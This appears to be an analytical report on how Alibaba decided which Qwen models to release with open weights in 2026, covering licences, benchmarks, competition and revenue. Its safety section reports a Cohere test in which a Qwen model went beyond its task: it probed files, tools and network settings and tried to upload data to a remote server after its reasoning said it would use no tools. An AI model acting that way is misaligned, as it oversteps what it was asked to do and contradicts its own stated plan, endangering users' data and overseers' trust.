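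The assurance had limits. Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), promised the open-source community "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". Two months earlier, the company had released an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, too large for almost any individual developer to run.

Alibaba released the first of the selected models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 16 April. Alibaba Cloud reported in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Wan2.7 Tops Design Arena* that the model was significantly better at agentic programming than the Qwen3.5 model of the same size, and beat the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B on several tests of spatial reasoning. Customers could also pay to use it through Alibaba's API under the name Qwen3.6-Flash. Alibaba also released the weights of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6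 model.

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 20 April and Qwen3.7-Max in May, both closed. Shen's *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips* reported the second launch from Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou. Alibaba had already released three closed Max models before Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, so accounts that call it the company's first closed flagship are wrong.

Some of these launches continued lines that Alibaba had always sold as closed models, while others belonged to lines whose weights it had recently released for free. Press accounts often treated them all as a single shift from open to closed.

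| Tier or type | Before 30 March 2026 | From 30 March to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Closed: Qwen-Max-0428, Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max | Closed: Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max |
| Plus | Closed: Qwen2.5-Plus; open: Qwen3.5-Plus | Closed: Qwen3.6-Plus |
| Omni | Open: Qwen3-Omni | Closed: Qwen3.5-Omni |
| Models of 27 to 35 billion parameters | Open: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B | Open: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B |

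Nothing changed for the Max tier or the mid-sized models. The Plus and Omni models are evidence against a fixed boundary between open and closed models, and the evidence is stronger for Omni. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Ye Jieping, an Alibaba Cloud vice-president, presented Qwen as open at every size and in every medium. Eight months later, Alibaba's newest model for combined speech, images and video was available only through its own servers.

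Alibaba Cloud explained the Omni decision by citing Hugging Face download figures and saying that the series was relatively unpopular with developers, Hwang reports. Yet after its release in 2025, an open Qwen3-Omni model had topped the site's trending list, according to Jiang's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish*. Both statements can be true, since a trending list measures short-term interest and a model can top it without matching the total downloads of other Qwen series. But low demand is an odd reason to keep a model closed when the company has already trained it and could publish it at little expense. The explanation makes more sense if Alibaba expected that opening the model would lose it some paying customers and gain it few developers.

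Alibaba has been less consistent with the Plus tier. It sold Qwen2.5-Plus as a closed model in 2024, released the Qwen3.5 version with open weights, and then returned to its earlier practice by keeping Qwen3.6-Plus closed. The boundary between open and closed models therefore moves from one generation to the next, even if, as a defender of the fixed-tier reading could argue, Plus was a paid tier all along and Qwen3.5 was the exception.

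The biggest practical loss was among the largest open models. The largest open Qwen3.5 model had 397 billion parameters, while the larger of the two open Qwen3.6 models had 35 billion, less than a tenth as many. These totals exaggerate the difference in computing, because the other Qwen3.6 model is dense and uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 17 billion for the old flagship. Still, an organisation running its service on the 397-billion model could not download a Qwen3.6 successor of similar size. It could keep the old weights, switch to a smaller model or pay for Qwen3.6-Plus.

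Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote that a flagship with state-of-the-art performance always came first and that releasing smaller and less competitive models was not especially urgent. Those priorities can explain why the open models came out two weeks after Plus, but not why Plus itself, a finished model already serving customers, stayed closed.

That spring, Alibaba also ended free access to its hosted models through Qwen accounts, according to the Qwen team's notes for Qwen Code, the company's programming agent. It cut the allowance from 1,000 requests a day to 100 on 13 April and withdrew it on 15 April. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* listed a charge for Qwen Code among the signs of a turn to revenue, though the program remained open source and people could still run it with a model on their own computer. A company short of computing power might also have ended free access without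 changing its mind about publishing weights.

By May, Qwen3.7-Max had met the sceptics' condition about quality. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* called it the most intelligent Chinese language model, based on the Artificial Analysis index, where Qwen3-Max had ranked below a free Qwen model eight months earlier. If Alibaba closes whatever is good enough to sell, it now had its strongest reason yet to keep the next Max closed too, but it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August.

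## Why did Alibaba open one Max model in August 2026 and close the next in November?

Alibaba does not appear to have explained why it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and withheld those of Qwen4-Max. Competition from Moonshot probably contributed to the first decision, because its slightly better model was already free to download. The second decision looks more commercial than safety-related, though the evidence for any motive is indirect.

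### From Kimi K3 to an open Max

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and gave a date for publishing its weights. Two days later Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and promised to open it as well. Kimi K3 was the larger of the two, with 2.8 trillion parameters to Qwen's 2.4 trillion, according to Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*

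Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max through its API on 3 August but still had not released the weights. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* criticised the company for promising them only for "next week", without the date, licence or model card people needed to plan for the release. There was some reason to doubt the promise, since Alibaba had promised to open two Max models in February 2025 and never did.

This time Alibaba kept its promise and released the weights. According to Qwen's release log, the Max model's weights came out on 12 August and those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* put both releases within a week of the launch, which is a few days too early.

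### What the download left out

The downloadable model has a different name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which refers to its 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. For each token, it runs ten of its 512 experts, plus one more that is always on. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8-Max, the version on Alibaba's servers, is based on this model "with more features".

The hosted version reads images and video, can answer with or without reasoning first, and comes with built-in tools. The downloadable version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. It accepts 262,144 tokens by default, compared with a million for the hosted version, but users can extend its limit to about a million, according to the model card.

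The loss of vision matters even for some work that seems to involve only text. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains that Alibaba trained the model to look at its own output, such as a finished web page, and fix the problems it sees. A company that runs the downloaded version cannot use that ability. The 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, came with all its features.

Few organisations can run the large model. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, describes how to run it on 16 graphics processors in two machines. A version compressed to four bits per weight runs on eight of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The model's page on Hugging Face showed 3,832 downloads in a month. This figure understates the model's use, because a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one download, but it suggests the release mattered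 most to companies that sell access to models.

### Who has to negotiate with Alibaba?

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max under custom terms that let most people use, change and redistribute it for free. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. The main restriction applies to businesses that sell access to models or sell AI work assistants. They need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that internal use is exempt and that the rule excludes some single-purpose tools.

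A software company that runs Qwen3.8-Max on its own servers to help its accountants owes Alibaba nothing, however large it is. If it builds a coding assistant on the model and earns $30 million a year from it, with no other revenue, it needs no special permission, but at $60 million it has to negotiate. If it instead sells a translation app and earns $300 million a year, it probably needs no separate licence, but it has to display the model's name because it earns $25 million a month.

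Accounts of the licence differ on which revenue counts towards the $50 million. Forkast refers to the business's total revenue, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to revenue from services built on the model. A company such as Amazon would need Alibaba's agreement before its first sale of Qwen3.8-Max on the first reading, but only after that service had grown on the second. Either way, Alibaba could ask a large host for a share of its revenue, which it could not do under Apache 2.0.

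eWeek expects successful companies to outgrow the free 27-billion model, move up to Max and then "inevitably" reach the $50 million limit. That overstates the limit's reach, because most businesses sell neither model access nor work assistants.

On 24 August Alibaba released a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a stricter rule for hosts. Its licence requires any company in the model-hosting or work-assistant business, whatever its revenue, to get permission before using the model commercially. Internal use is again exempt.

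| | Qwen3.8-Max (download) | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights released | 12 August | 14 August | 24 August |
| Parameters | 2.4 trillion (95 billion active) | 27 billion (all active) | 125 billion (6 billion active) |
| Licence | Custom | Apache 2.0 | Custom |
| Use inside a company | Free | Free | Free |
| Selling access to the model | Separate licence above $50 million a year | Free | Separate licence at any revenue |

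These limits reduce what Alibaba loses by opening a model. Large rival clouds cannot simply use the weights to compete with Alibaba's API, while small hosts, researchers and companies with their own hardware can still use Qwen3.8-Max. The restrictions may also have a legal drawback. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, and the licence for Flash-Next may not qualify, according to Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

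### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched the model on 16 November. It did not make the weights available for download, returning to its usual practice for Max models.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3 August 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Weights | Open from 12 August (text only) | Closed |
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in a lookup table |
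| Active parameters | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $2.00 / $6.00 | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, a coding test (Alibaba's figures) | 56.6 | 75.7 |

The new model is cheaper to use than its price per token suggests, because it also needs fewer tokens. Stan reports that the average cost per task on Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

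Alibaba had already published much of Qwen4-Max's design. In August it released Flash-Next, a preview of the Qwen4 architecture with a new form of sparse attention, which saves work by skipping parts of a long input. Flash-Next also has adjustable gates between its layers and a large table that stores information about short fragments of text. Looking something up there takes less computing than running more experts, and the table is easier to keep outside a chip's scarce fast memory. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the same three features in Qwen4-Max. Competitors could therefore study the method in a small model without being able to copy the results of training it at full size.

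Deutscher also reports that Alibaba plans to open smaller models built on the same technology, but gives no date. If they appear, the Qwen4 generation will look much like Qwen3.6, with smaller models open and Max closed.

### How close to the frontier was each model?

Constantin reports that Alibaba called Qwen3.8 the world's second-best model. When the model was released, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth overall, with 58 points on the company's Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max and 57 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3.8 came second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3 with 60.

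Qwen3.8-Max did better on some narrower tests. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it had the best score of any model on simulated banking requests. In blind votes on Arena.ai, it ranked second for vision and fourth for building web pages. The vision result does not apply to the downloadable version, which cannot read images. Qwen3.8-Max also did not stay near the top among Chinese models for long. Two days after Alibaba published the weights, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60 on the Intelligence Index.

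The evidence for Qwen4-Max's performance at launch came from Alibaba's own charts, and the results were mixed. The model narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE 1.1, by 75.7 to 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it managed only 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, according to Stan. It was clearly better than its predecessor, but these scores do not place it first even among Chinese models.

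### Competition

In August Alibaba had little to lose by opening its best model. Kimi K3 scored two points higher than Qwen3.8-Max on the Intelligence Index and cost less per task ($0.86 versus $1.13), so Alibaba would have struggled to charge extra for a closed Qwen3.8-Max. This is close to the open-rival case in the earlier trade-off table, where opening a Max model becomes worthwhile.

The dates are weaker evidence, because although Alibaba previewed the model two days after Kimi K3 appeared, it must have trained most or all of the model before K3 came out and could have already decided to open it. Alibaba may also have chosen 19 July because of the conference. DeepSeek is less likely to have prompted the promise. noze notes that DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Flash 0731 under the permissive MIT licence in the same weeks, but the model's name suggests it came out on 31 July, after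 Alibaba had made the promise. The release could still have made the promise more embarrassing to break.

Competition explains the November decision less well. People could still download Kimi K3, and its successor had beaten Qwen4-Max on one of the main coding tests. If a strong open rival were enough reason to open a Max model, Alibaba would probably have opened Qwen4-Max too.

Alibaba may have judged its own position differently, however. Its August model trailed a free one, while in November it said that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. A company that believes it is ahead has more to lose by publishing its weights. But Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, when it had no clear lead.

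### Revenue

The licences are the best evidence of a commercial motive. Qwen's terms for Flash-Next require businesses that offer AI work assistants to ask permission, and they list Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such assistants. Alibaba also sells Qwen4-Max through those two products and its API. So even when Alibaba opened models in August, it limited other companies' ability to use them to compete with its own services. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed protects those services further, because competitors can't get its weights at all.

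Closing the model also prevents other hosts from competing with Alibaba on price. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that most users would benefit from the open Max through outside hosts, which would compete to offer it cheaply. That is good for customers but takes API sales from Alibaba, which had set a target for model and application revenue by the end of 2026.

The price cut can fit this explanation, although a company that closes a model to earn more from it might be expected to charge more. Qwen4-Max has about 25% fewer active parameters than its predecessor, and Alibaba cut both prices by 25%. If the cost of running the model fell by a similar amount, Alibaba could have lowered the prices without giving up much of its margin. Using fewer active parameters also lets Alibaba serve more customers from the same chips, which is valuable while computing is scarce. New American chip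 restrictions are unlikely to have caused the decision, because the government announced them on the day of the launch, five days after the preview came out.

None of this explains why Alibaba's commercial judgement would have changed in three months. It could have released Qwen4-Max under the August licence and still made large hosts negotiate. Perhaps it found that the licence protected too little of its revenue, or that opening Qwen3.8-Max had already won the attention it wanted. There are no public figures on API sales before and after the August release to test either possibility.

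### Safety

To make Qwen4-Max safer, Alibaba removed training data intended to improve the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Stan, but kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

These measures do not clearly favour closed weights. Leaving out attack data makes a model safer to publish, although a model that can find flaws to fix them may still help an attacker. Safety training is a better argument for keeping the weights private, because anyone who has them, unlike a customer who uses only the API, can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Alibaba could have made this argument for closing its most capable model, but it is not reported to have done so.

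The launch also followed an embarrassing report about an open Qwen model. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test in which it asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting a malicious download. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

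Model weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, but developers often connect a model to software that runs the commands it writes, as Cohere did in this test. Data can therefore leave even when a model runs on private servers, unless the surrounding software blocks unwanted connections. Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet, so the upload failed.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the model attempted the upload in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that it wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere repeated the task. Cohere could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate, but outside researchers thought it was more likely a leftover from training. For example, if the model had been trained on tasks that saved files to Alibaba's storage, it might occasionally repeat those steps elsewhere. Cohere sells private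 AI systems to companies and governments, so it gains if they lose confidence in free Chinese models.

Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported that the company had still not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. By then people had downloaded Flash-Next from Hugging Face more than three million times.

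The incident is a poor explanation for closing Qwen4-Max. It involved a much smaller model, and a fault left over from training could appear in a model of any size. If the incident had turned Alibaba against open weights, the company would have had reason to withhold the smaller Qwen4 models too, yet three weeks after Cohere's report it announced plans to release them.
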